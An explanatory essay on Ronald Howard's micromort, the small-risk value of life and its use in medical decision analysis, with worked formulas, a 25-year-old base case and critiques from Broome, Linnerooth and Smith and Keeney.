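# Micromorts and the small-risk value of life: measuring medical outcomes in probability of death

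## Why minor and fatal medical outcomes are hard to compare

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer and a founder of decision analysis (the formal study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain), introduced the unit around 1980 so that people could put a price on small risks to their own lives. Researchers in medical computing later used that price to place outcomes as different as two weeks of antibiotics and an untreated lymphoma on a single scale, which measures each outcome by the highest probability of immediate, painless death that a person would accept to escape it and be healthy.

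Doctors need such a scale because they often have to weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely grave one. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) takes its examples from diseases of the lymph nodes. Mononucleosis, a benign infection, can look like Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, under the microscope. Suppose a pathologist puts the chance of mononucleosis at 0.9 and the chance of Hodgkin's disease at 0.1 (the figures are illustrative). The patient can start cancer treatment now or wait for clearer signs. Waiting lowers the chance of long-term survival if the disease is Hodgkin's. Starting now carries a 0.9 chance of undergoing chemotherapy and radiotherapy unnecessarily. According to *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991), this treatment is likely to leave the patient sterile and raises the risk of other cancers.

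In their other example, a patient has a 1-in-1,000 chance of having syphilis, which antibiotics would treat. Let *a* be the harm of taking the antibiotics and *L* the harm of leaving syphilis untreated. If the drugs work, treatment causes harm *a* for certain, while doing nothing causes harm *L* with probability 0.001. Treatment is better when *a* is smaller than 0.001 × *L*, meaning that untreated syphilis is more than a thousand times as bad as a course of antibiotics. Medical knowledge can supply the 0.001 but not the ratio of the two harms, which has no meaning until both have numbers on the same scale.

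### Probability, utility and the standard gamble

Decision analysts treat a probability as a degree of belief. In a 1968 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard contrasts this with the more familiar view that a coin "has" a probability of landing heads, a physical property that one could measure by tossing it many times. He argues that a person "assigns" the probability using whatever they know about the coin, and that the coin is fair if nothing in the evidence favours heads over tails. The same mathematical rules apply to both views. The difference matters in medicine because nobody can repeat a patient's case many times and count the outcomes, but a pathologist who has looked at the tissue can still state a belief about it as a probability, such as 0.1, and revise it when a new test comes back.

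The other ingredient is utility, a number for how good an outcome is in the eyes of the person who will live with it. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Decision theory tells the person to take the action for which this sum is largest. In the Hodgkin's example, treating at once beats waiting when

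Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having Hodgkin's disease and a 90% chance of having mononucleosis. Treating early has the higher expected utility if 0.1 times the utility that early treatment saves a patient with Hodgkin's disease is greater than 0.9 times the utility that needless treatment takes from a patient with mononucleosis.

The patient should accept treatment if delay would do more than nine times as much damage as needless therapy. Two patients with the same tissue and the same probabilities can reasonably make different choices, because one may want children more than anything while the other may already have them.

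Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying every utility in a problem by ten and adding three changes every expected utility in the same way, so the best action stays the best. A utility of 0.7 therefore means nothing by itself, just as "20 degrees" is uninformative without knowing whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. Celsius fixed his scale by assigning numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water. One fixed point would have left the size of a degree undefined. A utility scale likewise needs two outcomes with agreed numbers, and the person's own preferences then determine the rest.

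Medical decision analysts commonly give full health the value 1 and death the value 0, and find the values in between with a question known as the standard gamble. The patient imagines a choice between living in some state of health for certain and taking a gamble, which brings full health with probability 1 − p and immediate, painless death with probability p. The interviewer varies p until the patient cannot choose. At that point the two options have equal utility, so

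u(state) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

If a patient would accept at most a 20 percent risk of death to be cured of a condition, the condition has a utility of 0.8 for that patient, and its death-equivalent is 20 percent. Heckerman and colleagues present the same gamble as the offer of a magic pill that either cures or kills.

People can say what risk of death they would accept to avoid a serious illness, though the question is unpleasant. It works much less well for a two-week course of antibiotics. Almost nobody would accept a 1 percent risk of death to avoid the tablets, and the true answer may be something like five in a million. Few people can tell by introspection whether they would accept five in a million or fifty in a million.

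### Where a money scale breaks down

Money is a familiar measure of minor harms. Most people can say roughly what they would pay to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, because they make similar choices whenever they pay for a more comfortable seat or a quicker appointment. The obvious next step is to measure grave harms in money too, by asking how much people would have to be paid to accept a risk of death.

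Suppose someone asks for $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. If the price rose in proportion to the risk, the same person would accept certain death for $10 million, but they could reasonably refuse. Heckerman and Nathwani use this example to show why early attempts to measure minor and major outcomes in one unit were "fraught with paradoxes".

In a 1984 paper, "On Fates Comparable to Death", Howard described the incremental fallacy, the belief that a person's price for accepting a small extra risk of death reveals the payment that person should accept for being killed. This belief wrongly assumes that the price per unit of risk is constant. Howard argued that the price of each additional unit should rise as the total risk rises. Money is also worth less to someone who will probably not be alive to spend it.

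People accept small risks of death for small benefits, as when they cross a busy road to save a few minutes. So the person who would accept $1,000 for a small risk was not confused, and a usable theory has to allow for both accepting that sum and refusing any sum for a large risk.

A similar difficulty arises when people pay to be safer. Howard (1980), in *The Theory and Application of Decision Analysis*, a report to the US Defense Department's research agency, pointed out that a person may turn down any amount of money to take a large enough risk, yet can pay no more than their current wealth to avoid certain death. A simple money scale therefore can't give the same death a single price. Howard built a model in which the two answers are consistent, and the price a person would accept to take a risk converges with the price they would pay to avoid it as the risk becomes small.

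Economists and courts avoided these puzzles by ignoring the person's own preferences and adding up something easier to observe, such as future earnings, life insurance or the damages awarded in lawsuits. Howard called this the altruistic fallacy, because such sums mainly measure what a life is worth to other people. Judged by future earnings, the life of a retired woman with no dependants and no insurance is worth almost nothing, but that figure is a poor guide to how much risk she would run for $1,000. Such figures help a court work out what a family has lost, but they are the wrong basis for deciding how much danger the woman herself should accept. In Howard's view they are usually too low, so a designer or official who relies on them exposes people to more risk than they would willingly accept.

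### The micromort

Howard's remedy was to keep the price of risk but apply it only to small risks. The person in the example wanted $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, or 100 micromorts, which is $10 per micromort. Multiplying by a million gives a "value of life" of $10 million. Howard called this the small-risk value of life: the money a person requires or would pay per unit of death probability when that probability is very small. The two figures are equivalent, but "$10 per micromort" reads as a price for small purchases, so it doesn't invite the incremental fallacy as "$10 million for a life" does. Howard's 1984 paper concedes that the change is only cosmetic, but adds that "we should remember the size of the cosmetic industry." By Howard's account, the price holds up to about 1,000 micromorts.

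Motor vehicles killed about 53,000 Americans in 1966. Howard's 1980 paper, "On Making Life and Death Decisions", converts this to 270 micromorts per person per year. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* puts a general anaesthetic at 10 micromorts and a marathon at 7.

Popular lists of this sort report population averages, which are only a starting point if a probability is a degree of belief. When Howard presented the 1980 paper, a listener objected to its figure of 100 micromorts a year for falls, since about 90 percent of the people who die that way are 65 or older. Howard agreed that a 20-year-old should use a probability that describes their own risk, while remembering that people tend to think they drive better than others. The number of micromorts assigned to an activity therefore depends on the person assessing their risk and what they know, even though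 a micromort is a fixed amount of probability.

Howard (1934–2024) came to the subject from engineering. According to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, he earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, moved to Stanford in 1965, and introduced "decision analysis" under that name at a Boston conference that year. OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a memorial article by four colleagues, traces his view of probability to the physicist Edwin Jaynes and to Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose work Howard learned French to read.

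Howard's work on risks to life began with unpublished notes in May 1977. A year later he, Daniel Owen and James Matheson gave a paper on the safety of nuclear reactors, which Howard and Matheson also reprint. It compared the values of life implicit in various public decisions, including $140,000 in the design of roads and $5 million in proposed rules for radioactive waste from reactors. A dollar would prevent more deaths if it were spent on roads instead of on meeting the waste rules, so using a single value everywhere would reduce the expected number of deaths without extra spending.

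The word "micromort" does not appear in that 1978 paper or in the abstract of Howard's long report, *Life and Death Decision Analysis*, issued in December 1979. The 1980 paper defines the word and gives it a symbol. Howard wrote that paper for a General Motors symposium held in October 1979, and Schwing and Albers (1980) edited the proceedings, *Societal risk assessment*. The printed version cites the December report, so he must have revised the paper after the symposium. The word therefore dates from 1980 at the latest, the year usually given for its coinage, though Howard may have used it earlier in the full report or in a symposium paper of October 1978.

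The 1984 paper extended the method from death to disability. *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1989) addressed doctors directly and proposed the "microprobability", a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of any stated outcome, as the unit for most medical risks. A micromort is one microprobability of death. The 1989 paper's worked example is a woman who must decide whether to have an arteriogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels, for a suspected malformation in her brain.

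### Whose value it is

The method rests on an ethical premise, which Howard stated before any equation. Each person, and only that person, has the right to make or delegate decisions about risks to their own life. The 1980 paper uses this premise to derive the rule that no one may impose a large risk on another without consent. The rule is limited to large risks because nearly everyone endangers everyone else a little.

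The premise means that the price of a micromort has to come from the person who runs the risk. At the symposium, a questioner asked Howard how to combine the figures of people of different ages and incomes for use in public policy. "That's precisely what I would not do," he replied. He would, however, supply a common figure for a flying club of three or four members choosing an aeroplane, because they had agreed to decide that way. He feared that anyone with the power to value other people's lives could make the value as small as they liked.

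A county health commissioner in Howard's audience was not persuaded. She had to decide how much taxpayers' money to spend on keeping an industrial solvent out of wells, and somebody had to take responsibility for that decision. Howard answered that he did not like health commissions making decisions about his life. This did not solve her problem, because neighbours who drink from the same well cannot each choose their own level of purity. Public agencies handle such cases with the value of a statistical life, which is an average across a population. Howard's premise rules out that kind of averaging unless the people concerned have consented to it.

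The premise is much easier to accept in the consulting room, where one can adopt it without sharing Howard's politics. The harm of a wrong diagnosis falls mainly on one identifiable person, who can usually be asked what they prefer. Heckerman and Nathwani reach the same position from medicine. They describe the pathologist as "only a provider of information" and argue that the choice between treating and waiting should depend on the patient's utilities.

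## How much money offsets a risk of death: Howard's model

Howard derived the price of a small risk of death algebraically from four inputs that a person supplies. Two are preferences, described in his 1980 paper, which Howard and Matheson reprint: how the person would trade money to spend against years to live, and how much they dislike gambling with either. The abstract of his longer 1979 report lists the other two: probabilities for how long they will live, and the terms on which they can turn cash today into income later.

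The 1980 version is the simplest that Howard used. It leaves out taxes on the payment and gives no value to money left to heirs. Someone who cared about their heirs would usually accept a lower payment, because the money would do some good even if they died.

### Describing a life in dollars and years

Howard begins by asking how much the person expects to consume in each future year, in today's dollars. He then asks what steady amount, consumed every year for life, the person would find just as good as that uneven stream. Only consumption above bare survival counts. This steady amount is the person's constant annual consumption, *c*. The model also uses the person's remaining length of life, *l*. The person assigns probabilities to the possible values of *l*, and its average is *L*.

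Further questions establish which combinations of consumption and lifespan the person likes equally well. For his example Howard assumed that the answers fit a simple formula:

w = c × (l/L)^η

Here *w* is the "worth" of a life, in dollars per year. It is the yearly consumption that, over a life of expected length, would be as good as a given combination of money and years. A person who lives exactly the expected time therefore has a worth equal to *c*. The exponent η (eta) sets how much length matters. With η = 2, a person who loses 1 percent of their remaining life needs about 2 percent more consumption to compensate, and a life of half the expected length has a quarter of the worth. Howard cautioned in 1984 that the formula uses percentage changes and may not suit people with very little time left.

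Worth ranks lives whose length is known. To rank uncertain ones, Howard gave each level of worth a utility:

u(w) = −exp(−w/ρ)

where exp(z) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Utility is −1 when worth is zero, and it climbs towards 0 as worth increases, without ever reaching it. Each additional thousand dollars a year therefore adds less than the one before. The constant ρ (rho) is the person's risk tolerance, also in dollars per year. Someone with a risk tolerance of $6,000 is roughly indifferent to a coin toss that would either raise their yearly consumption by $6,000 or cut it by $3,000.

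Immediate death makes *l* zero, so its worth is zero and its utility is −1. Howard's formula gives the same utility to decades of living at bare survival, because *c* is then zero. Treating such a life as no better than death is a strong assumption, and it determines the most that a person would pay for safety.

The last piece connects a lump sum to yearly consumption. Howard assumed that a person who receives money uses it to buy an annuity, a contract that pays a fixed amount every year until the buyer dies. The seller earns interest at rate *i*, agrees with the buyer about the chances of survival, and takes no profit. If the buyer were certain to live *l* years, an annuity of one dollar a year, starting at once, would cost

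1 + 1/(1+i) + 1/(1+i)² + … = [(1+i)/i] × [1 − (1+i)^(−l)]

with *l* terms on the left. Averaging this cost over the possible lengths of life and taking the reciprocal gives the yearly income that one dollar buys:

ζ = [i/(1+i)] / (1 − E[(1+i)^(−l)])

E[…] is the average over all the lifetimes the person might have, weighted by their probabilities. A payment of *x* dollars raises yearly consumption from *c* to c + ζx.

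### The black pill

In Howard's first thought experiment, someone offers a person *x* dollars to swallow a pill that kills instantly and painlessly with probability *p*. A person who refuses faces the same uncertain future as before. A person who accepts either survives to face that future with *x* more dollars to spend, or dies and enjoys nothing more.

The algebra is easier to follow with one abbreviation. Let

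g(c) = E[exp(−w/ρ)]

be the average of exp(−w/ρ) when yearly consumption is *c*. The expected utility of the person's future is then −g(c). Since the best imaginable life has a utility of 0 and death has a utility of −1, g(c) measures how far the person's present prospects fall short of the best imaginable life, on a scale where death falls short by 1.

Refusing the pill has an expected utility of −g(c). Accepting it leads to a utility of −g(c + ζx) with probability 1 − p, and to −1 with probability p. The person is indifferent when the two sides match:

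g(c) = (1 − p) × g(c + ζx) + p

Solving for the risk that a payment of *x* just offsets gives

p = [g(c) − g(c + ζx)] / [1 − g(c + ζx)]

Howard used a computer to turn this around and find the payment for each risk.

Now let the payment grow without limit. The richer the survivor, the closer g(c + ζx) comes to zero, and the closer *p* comes to

p_max = g(c) = E[exp(−w/ρ)]

No sum of money will persuade a person to accept a risk of death at or above a certain ceiling. The ceiling is the chance of death at which the person would be indifferent between their present life and a gamble on unlimited wealth or death. This is a standard gamble with unlimited wealth in place of full health. People who already live well by their own standards have little to gain from more money, so their ceiling is low.

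At the other end of the range, a very small payment raises yearly consumption by ζx and reduces *g* by ζx × m, where

m = (1/ρ) × E[(l/L)^η × exp(−w/ρ)]

is the gain in expected utility from one more dollar a year. The top of the formula for *p* is then close to ζxm and the bottom is close to 1 − g(c). Dividing *x* by *p* gives a ratio that settles down to a fixed number as both shrink:

x/p → v = [1 − g(c)] / (ζm)

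This ratio, the small-risk value of life, is the utility the person would lose by dying now divided by the utility they would get from having one extra dollar. It is high for someone with a good life to lose and little need for another dollar.

### The white pill

The second thought experiment starts with a danger the person already faces, such as an operation that kills with probability *p*. A white pill would eliminate the risk. Howard asks for the largest amount *x* the person would pay for it, and assumes the person can raise the money by giving up ζx of consumption every year for life.

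Buying the pill guarantees survival on a smaller income, with an expected utility of −g(c − ζx). Declining it leaves the person with −g(c) if they survive and −1 if they don't. At the point of indifference,

g(c − ζx) = (1 − p) × g(c) + p

so that

p = [g(c − ζx) − g(c)] / [1 − g(c)]

If death is otherwise certain, *p* is 1, and the equation holds only when g(c − ζx) is also 1. That happens when c − ζx is zero and the person has signed away everything above bare survival. The payment is then

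x = c/ζ

which Howard called the economic value of life, the cost of an annuity that would pay for the person's consumption above survival. Paying more than this would push the person below subsistence, which the model ranks as worse than death.

The abstract of the 1979 report gives the limit as the person's "current wealth", which is accurate only if wealth includes future income. A young man with an empty bank account but a good salary ahead of him could pledge a large part of that salary to save his life. Howard assumes an annuity market, so his model ignores any limit on how much the man could raise at short notice.

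For small risks, the white pill gives the same price as the black pill. A small loss of income raises *g* at the rate *m*, just as a small gain lowers it, so the ratio of *x* to *p* again approaches [1 − g(c)]/(ζm). The prices match for any smooth utility curve, not just Howard's, because such a curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so a dollar lost and a dollar gained change utility by nearly the same amount.

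### A man of 25

Howard's "base case" is a 25-year-old man with $20,000 a year to spend beyond what he needs to survive. The probabilities of how long he will live come from a table of deaths among white American men, which gives him an average of 46.2 more years. He has an η of 2 and a risk tolerance of $6,000, and the interest rate is 5 percent.

A risk tolerance of $6,000 makes him quite cautious. In the 1984 paper, Howard illustrates this with a gamble that offers a two-thirds chance of $32,000 a year and a one-third chance of $14,000. The average is $26,000, yet the man is roughly indifferent between the gamble and his present $20,000.

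With these inputs, the annuity formula gives a ζ of about 0.0551, so he would pay $18.15 for each dollar of yearly income. The economic value of his life is $20,000 divided by 0.0551, or $363,000. His small-risk value is $2.43 million, about 6.7 times as much. That is $2.43 per micromort, in dollars from around 1980.

He should therefore accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for any payment above $243, and should pay up to about the same amount to remove such a risk. The required payment stays roughly proportional to the risk up to about 1 in 100, then rises faster and becomes infinite at a p_max of 0.103. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a risk of 0.167, so he would not play for any amount of money.

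The same method covers the many dangers that are spread over years. Howard changed the man's chance of dying in each future year, recalculated the probabilities of each length of life, and looked for the payment that would leave him as well off as before. Adding 250 micromorts to every year, about the risk from cars in the United States at the time, shortens his life expectancy by 0.3 years. He would want $13,000 at once, or $700 a year, to accept this. At $2.43 each, 250 micromorts come to $608 a year, which is fairly close to the $700 from the full calculation. Doubling his chance of death in every year, which Howard says some people considered equivalent to heavy smoking, shortens his life expectancy by 7.8 years, and he would want $212,000 at once, or $12,400 a year.

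The payments come to about $43,000 per expected year of life lost in the first case and $27,000 in the second, so they are not proportional to the life expectancy lost. When a listener at the 1979 symposium asked about this, Howard replied that the calculation is nonlinear. He added that people wrongly imagine the lost years coming off the end of life, when a greater hazard changes the chance of dying at every age.

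### A simplified case

Howard's results need a life table and a computer, but a simplified version fits on the back of an envelope. Suppose that the man knows he will live for exactly his expected 46.2 years. Then l/L is always 1, the exponent η drops out, and worth is simply *c*. The averages disappear, leaving

g(c) = exp(−c/ρ)

and

v = (ρ/ζ) × (exp(c/ρ) − 1)

With the numbers above, c/ρ is 20,000/6,000, or 3.33, and exp(3.33) is about 28.0. Keeping Howard's annuity rate, ρ/ζ is 6,000/0.0551, or about $108,900. The small-risk value is therefore 108,900 × 27.0, or about $2.9 million. The ceiling p_max is 1/28.0, or about 0.036. (An annuity seller who also knew the date of death would charge slightly more per dollar of income, which would raise the small-risk value to about $3.05 million.)

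The payments have exact formulas too. To accept a risk *p*, the simplified man needs

x = (ρ/ζ) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p × exp(c/ρ))]

and to remove it he would pay at most

x = (ρ/ζ) × ln[1 + p × (exp(c/ρ) − 1)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares both amounts with what he would pay or require if the price per unit of risk never changed.

| Risk of death | Least he would accept to take the risk | Most he would pay to remove it | Risk × small-risk value |
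|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $295 | $294 | $294 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,987 | $2,905 | $2,944 |
| 1 in 100 | $34,700 | $26,100 | $29,400 |
| 3 in 100 | $197,000 | $64,700 | $88,300 |
| 1 in 10 | no sum is enough | $143,000 | $294,000 |
| 1 in 2 | no sum is enough | $291,000 | $1.47 million |
| Certain | no sum is enough | $363,000 | $2.94 million |

The two payments are within 3 percent of each other at 1,000 micromorts, but one is three times the other at 30,000 micromorts, where the constant price is a poor estimate of either.

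The simplified results differ from Howard's because a real 25-year-old might die young anyway. If he were going to die at 35, his worth would be only $937 a year, and exp(−w/ρ) would be 0.86, nearly as bad as dying today. If he were going to live to 71, it would be 0.036. A modest chance of an early death therefore raises the average from 0.036 to 0.103. Because his prospects are worse than those of a man guaranteed 46 more years, he might accept a larger risk in exchange for riches.

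Uncertainty also lowers the small-risk value from $2.94 million to $2.43 million, for two reasons. The man has slightly less to lose, since 1 − g(c) falls from 0.964 to 0.897. An extra dollar a year is also worth more to him on average. That dollar does about three times as much good in Howard's formulas if he dies at 50 as if he lives to 71, because the shorter life has a much lower worth to begin with.

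### Refusing any sum for certain death

In the simplified case, the ratio of the small-risk value to the economic value is (exp(c/ρ) − 1)/(c/ρ), which is 8.1 for this man. It depends only on his consumption relative to his risk tolerance, and falls towards 1 as risk tolerance grows. The gap between the two values therefore comes from Howard's assumption about how quickly extra money becomes less valuable.

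A person with no aversion to risk makes a useful comparison. Replace Howard's curved utility with u(w) = w, and the black pill equation becomes c = (1 − p)(c + ζx), so that

x = (c/ζ) × p/(1 − p)

For small risks, this person's price is the economic value of life. The payment rises without limit only as *p* approaches 1, so a finite payment can offset any risk except certain death.

The factor 1/(1 − p) appears because a dead person can't spend the payment. *How to value a person's life* gives this as the reason why compensation gets harder as risk rises. This is correct, but it explains very little of the increase at moderate risks. At a 3 percent risk, 1/(1 − p) adds about 3 percent to the price, whereas the payment in the table is more than twice the proportional amount. Most of the difference arises because extra money becomes less valuable to a man who survives as the payment grows.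 Once he can buy almost everything he wants, another million does little to make up for an additional chance of death.

Linnerooth (1979), in *The Value of Human Life*, a review of economists' models, reaches the same resolution with a simpler set-up. A bachelor without heirs has a fixed sum *C* to consume over his life and survives an immediate danger with probability *P*. Death has a utility of zero, so his expected utility is P × U(C). Holding this constant while *P* changes slightly shows that his price per unit of survival probability is

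U(C) / (P × U′(C))

where U′(C) is the utility of one more dollar. As his chance of survival falls, he needs ever more money to keep his expected utility level, which raises U(C), lowers U′(C) and shrinks *P*. All three changes push the price up. Linnerooth credits the economist Bergstrom with pointing out that this removes the paradox of a man who sets an infinite value on his life yet accepts small chances of death for finite sums.

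As the payment rises, the bachelor on Linnerooth's curve accepts risks of death ever closer to certainty, whereas Howard's curve stops at a 10.3 percent risk. If U(C) can rise without bound, a large enough sum will offset any risk short of certain death. But Howard's exponential utility has an upper limit, so no sum can offset a risk that takes the bachelor's survival probability below P × U(C) divided by that limit. The ceiling on acceptable risk therefore depends on the choice of utility curve, and another curve that fitted the man's answers about moderate gambles equally well could move or remove it. Whichever curve is used, he would refuse any sum for certain death as long as money is useless to the dead.

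Linnerooth also notes the asymmetry that Howard had set out to explain, between what a person would demand to accept certain death and what they would pay to escape it. The amount they would demand is limited by what money can do for them, while the amount they would pay is limited by how much money they have.

### A model without annuities

Few people turn every windfall into an annuity, and fewer could buy one priced without a profit margin. In *Your Money or Your Life*, Smith and Keeney (2005) replaced the annuity with ordinary saving and borrowing. In their model, a person adjusts their spending each year as their income, health and chances of survival change. They asked how much Jack, a 30-year-old professor who earns $60,000 a year, should pay today to avoid an additional risk of death at age 40, or accept today to take it on.

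Jack's small-risk value for that danger is $6.435 million, or $6.435 per micromort. For a 1-in-1,000 risk, he should require $6,494 to accept it and pay up to $6,381 to avoid it. Both amounts are within 1 percent of $6,435, the result of multiplying the risk by the small-risk value. For a 1-in-100 risk, the amounts are $71,001 and $59,498. He should never pay more than about $1.1 million to remove the danger, however large it is, because he would have too little left to spend for survival to be worth having. He should not accept a risk above 0.057 for any payment.

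The curves have the same shape as Howard's, so the annuity did not cause that shape. This is good evidence for a constant price up to about 1,000 micromorts, but weaker evidence for the ceiling, because Smith and Keeney also used an exponential utility, which builds in the same limit on the value of money. Jack's price also changes with his age and career, as anyone's would.

### Prices and ignorance

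In *Trying to Value a Life*, John Broome (1978) objected to valuing deaths by pricing small risks. He started from the same premise as Howard, that no finite sum can compensate a person for immediate death because they could not use the money afterwards. Economists evaluating public projects had tried to avoid infinite costs by asking each member of the public what payment would offset a small risk, and adding up the answers. Broome called this an unfair use of people's ignorance.

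In one of his cases, a computer has put the names of the people a project will kill in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, everyone faces only a small risk and will accept a modest payment, so the project passes. If someone opened the box, the same people would die, but they would refuse any sum, so the compensation required would be infinite and the project would fail. In another case, the method ranks a project that kills a thousand unidentified people above one that kills a single known person.

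Broome concluded that "the measuring rod of money is not long enough to encompass life and death". He thought a test based on compensation could never settle whether a fatal project was wrong, but he did not think every such project was. He compared valuing life in money with valuing things in roses. If no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, it would not follow that a fine day was infinitely valuable.

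Howard's equations are consistent with Broome's premise. In the black pill tree, death has a utility of −1 whether the payment is ten dollars or ten billion, so the money never compensates anyone for dying. It improves the future in which the person survives. Someone who judges beforehand that this improvement is worth the risk makes a reasonable choice by taking the pill, even if they die.

Howard's model also applies to the sealed box. Suppose that the base-case man has agreed to take the black pill for $1,000 at a risk of 1 in 10,000, and that a box contains a note saying whether his pill is deadly. If he may read the note and then refuse the pill, opening the box removes the whole risk. It is therefore equivalent to a white pill, and he should pay about $243 for it.

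Broome's objection has more force when one party can find out who will die and another bears the risk. A seller who knew which pills were deadly could not fairly buy consent at $2.43 per micromort, because that price reflects only what the person taking the pill knows. The objection also applies when a government adds up the prices of a million people and can be confident that some of them will die. Howard refused on ethical grounds to do that sum for people who had not agreed to it, so his method avoids the cases where Broome's argument is strongest. The objection has less force for a patient deciding whether to have an operation, because nobody knows whether that patient will die, and waiting to find out is rarely an option.

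## What sets the price of a micromort, and where it stops applying

A single price per micromort is useful only over the range of risks where that price is constant. Howard called this range the safety region and put its upper limit at about 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 micromorts. In his model, a person facing risks within this range can multiply the number of micromorts by one price, whether they are buying safety or selling it. In surveys, however, people often give answers that are not proportional to the risk, and they ask for more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it.

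### The edge of the safety region

The simplified man of the last section, who knows exactly how long he will live, shows how the two prices part. For small risks, his payments are close to

least he would accept ≈ v × p × [1 + p + p(k − 1)/2]

most he would pay ≈ v × p × [1 − p(k − 1)/2]

where *v* is his small-risk value and *k* is exp(c/ρ), or 28.0 in his case. The lone *p* in the first bracket reflects the chance that he won't live to spend the payment, and p(k − 1)/2 reflects the declining usefulness of money. At 1 in 1,000 this second term is 1.35 percent, which hardly matters when the risk itself is usually a rough guess. At 1 in 100 it is 13.5 percent.

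There is no sharp change at 1,000 micromorts. For Howard's base-case man, whose lifespan is uncertain, expanding the full equations in the same way gives corrections of less than 1 percent at 1,000 micromorts and 8 or 9 percent at a 1 in 100 chance of death. If his risk tolerance were $3,000 instead of $6,000, the correction at 1,000 micromorts would still be only 2 or 3 percent, so Howard's limit leaves a margin even for someone who strongly dislikes gambling.

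Most dangers from products, jobs and roads fall inside the safety region. In the 1980 discussion that Howard and Matheson reprint, Howard said that the small-risk value suited highways as well as personal purchases such as cars. He added that risks above 1 in 1,000 arise "mainly in medical problems", because a doctor who recommends an operation is often talking about a risk of that size. A patient facing such a risk might need the detailed model. The micromort therefore suits only part of medicine, since many minor medical harms lie well inside the safety region and many treatments lie outside it.

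### What moves the price

Howard tested his base case by changing its inputs. The table gives his results as prices per micromort.

| Input | Lower price | Base case | Higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption | $10,000: $1.22 | $20,000: $2.43 | $30,000: $3.65 |
| Interest rate | 10%: $1.42 | 5%: $2.43 | 2.5%: $3.62 |
| Exponent η | 3: $2.42 | 2: $2.43 | 1: $2.54 |
| Age | 35: $2.16 | 25: $2.43 | 15: $2.67 |

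The price is the utility the man would lose by dying, divided by the utility he would get from one more dollar. It changes in exact proportion to consumption because Howard kept risk tolerance at 30 percent of consumption. A man with twice the income would then lose the same utility by dying, but get half as much from each extra dollar.

The interest rate affects the price of a micromort only by changing the cost of an annuity. A dollar of yearly income for life costs about $10.60 at an interest rate of 10 percent and $27 at 2.5 percent. When rates are low, a person needs a larger lump sum to buy the same improvement in their life.

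The exponent η, which sets how much length of life matters, has almost no effect on the price of a micromort. Raising it lowers the worth of a short life, which makes extra money more valuable to someone who dies early. But it also reduces how much each dollar adds to the worth of a short life, and these two effects nearly cancel.

Age matters a little more. The price falls by 11 percent between 25 and 35, mostly because an older man has fewer years to pay for, so a given sum buys him more income per year. Howard's formula measures every lifespan against the expected one at the person's current age, so it has no separate penalty for having fewer years left. Someone who thinks an old person loses less by dying will find the decline too small.

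Howard's table never varies risk tolerance alone, so it doesn't show that this input affects the price most. With his life table and everything else in the base case held fixed, a risk tolerance of $3,000 gives a price of about $6.80 per micromort, and one of $9,000 gives about $1.40. Risk tolerance is also the input people know least about. They have to infer it from their answers to imaginary gambles over a lifetime's income, and a modest change in those answers can double the price.

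Unsurprisingly, people put different prices on a micromort. M. G. Morgan of Carnegie-Mellon University asked Howard whether he planned to try the method on a large sample. Howard replied that he had only run class exercises, with people of different ages and situations, and had found "quite a bit of divergence". Some had small-risk values of $1 million ($1 per micromort) and others $50 million ($50 per micromort). He did not report how many people took part or how their values were distributed, so the range shows only that values can differ greatly. To accept a 100-micromort hazard, a person at the low end would want $100 and a person at the high end $5,000.

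### Risks that last for years

Many hazards return every year. If qₙ is the chance that a person alive at the start of year *n* dies during it, the chance of dying in exactly that year is

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ₋₁) × qₙ

Raising every *q* therefore moves deaths towards earlier years. When Howard added 250 micromorts to every year of the base-case man's life, simple multiplication gave a result close to that of the full calculation, because each year's addition was well inside the safety region.

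Doubling the man's yearly risk of death takes him out of the safety region in the first year, because that risk is already about 1,600 micromorts at age 25 and about 34,000 at 65 in Howard's life table. His price for the doubling therefore has to come from the full model.

The yearly price also limits how much the man should spend on safety. Using American accident statistics for 1966, Howard calculated that he should pay up to $656 a year to avoid all danger from motor vehicles, if that were possible.

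### Illness and background risk

A patient often faces a large risk already, and this can change the price of a small one. Take Linnerooth's bachelor without heirs again, with a sum *C* to spend and a chance *P* of surviving an immediate danger. The most he would pay, *x*, to raise that chance by a small amount δ satisfies

(P + δ) × U(C − x) = P × U(C)

For small amounts, this reduces to the earlier price, U(C) / [P × U′(C)], which rises as *P* falls. The economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser, in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996), called this the dead-anyway effect. A person who will probably die has little reason to save money, because they probably won't be alive to spend it.

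In Howard's model, the price of a micromort for someone already facing a risk of death is the usual price divided by the chance of survival. If the base-case man is about to have an operation with a 20 percent risk of death, he should pay $3.04 for the first micromort that a better surgeon removes, or $4.86 if the risk is 50 percent. He should pay less for each further micromort, because as he buys more safety he becomes poorer and more likely to survive, which makes his remaining money more valuable to him.

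The price per micromort also depends on how one counts them. Suppose this man, who has an even chance of surviving his operation, also faces a 100-micromort risk on the journey home. He makes the journey only if he lives, so it adds only 50 micromorts to his total risk of death. At $4.86 each, those 50 are worth $243, the same as 100 micromorts at the ordinary price of $2.43. A patient can use either count, but only with its matching price.

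The dead-anyway effect also depends on money being useless after death. Someone with a family may want to leave them as much as possible. *Life and Death Choices* imagines a person who gives up their life for $10 billion, payable to their estate, which makes their spouse and children rich. For such a person even certain death has a price, which Howard's simple model excludes. If a dollar is worth as much to them in their estate as in their pocket, a higher background risk no longer reduces the value of money to them, and the effect disappears.

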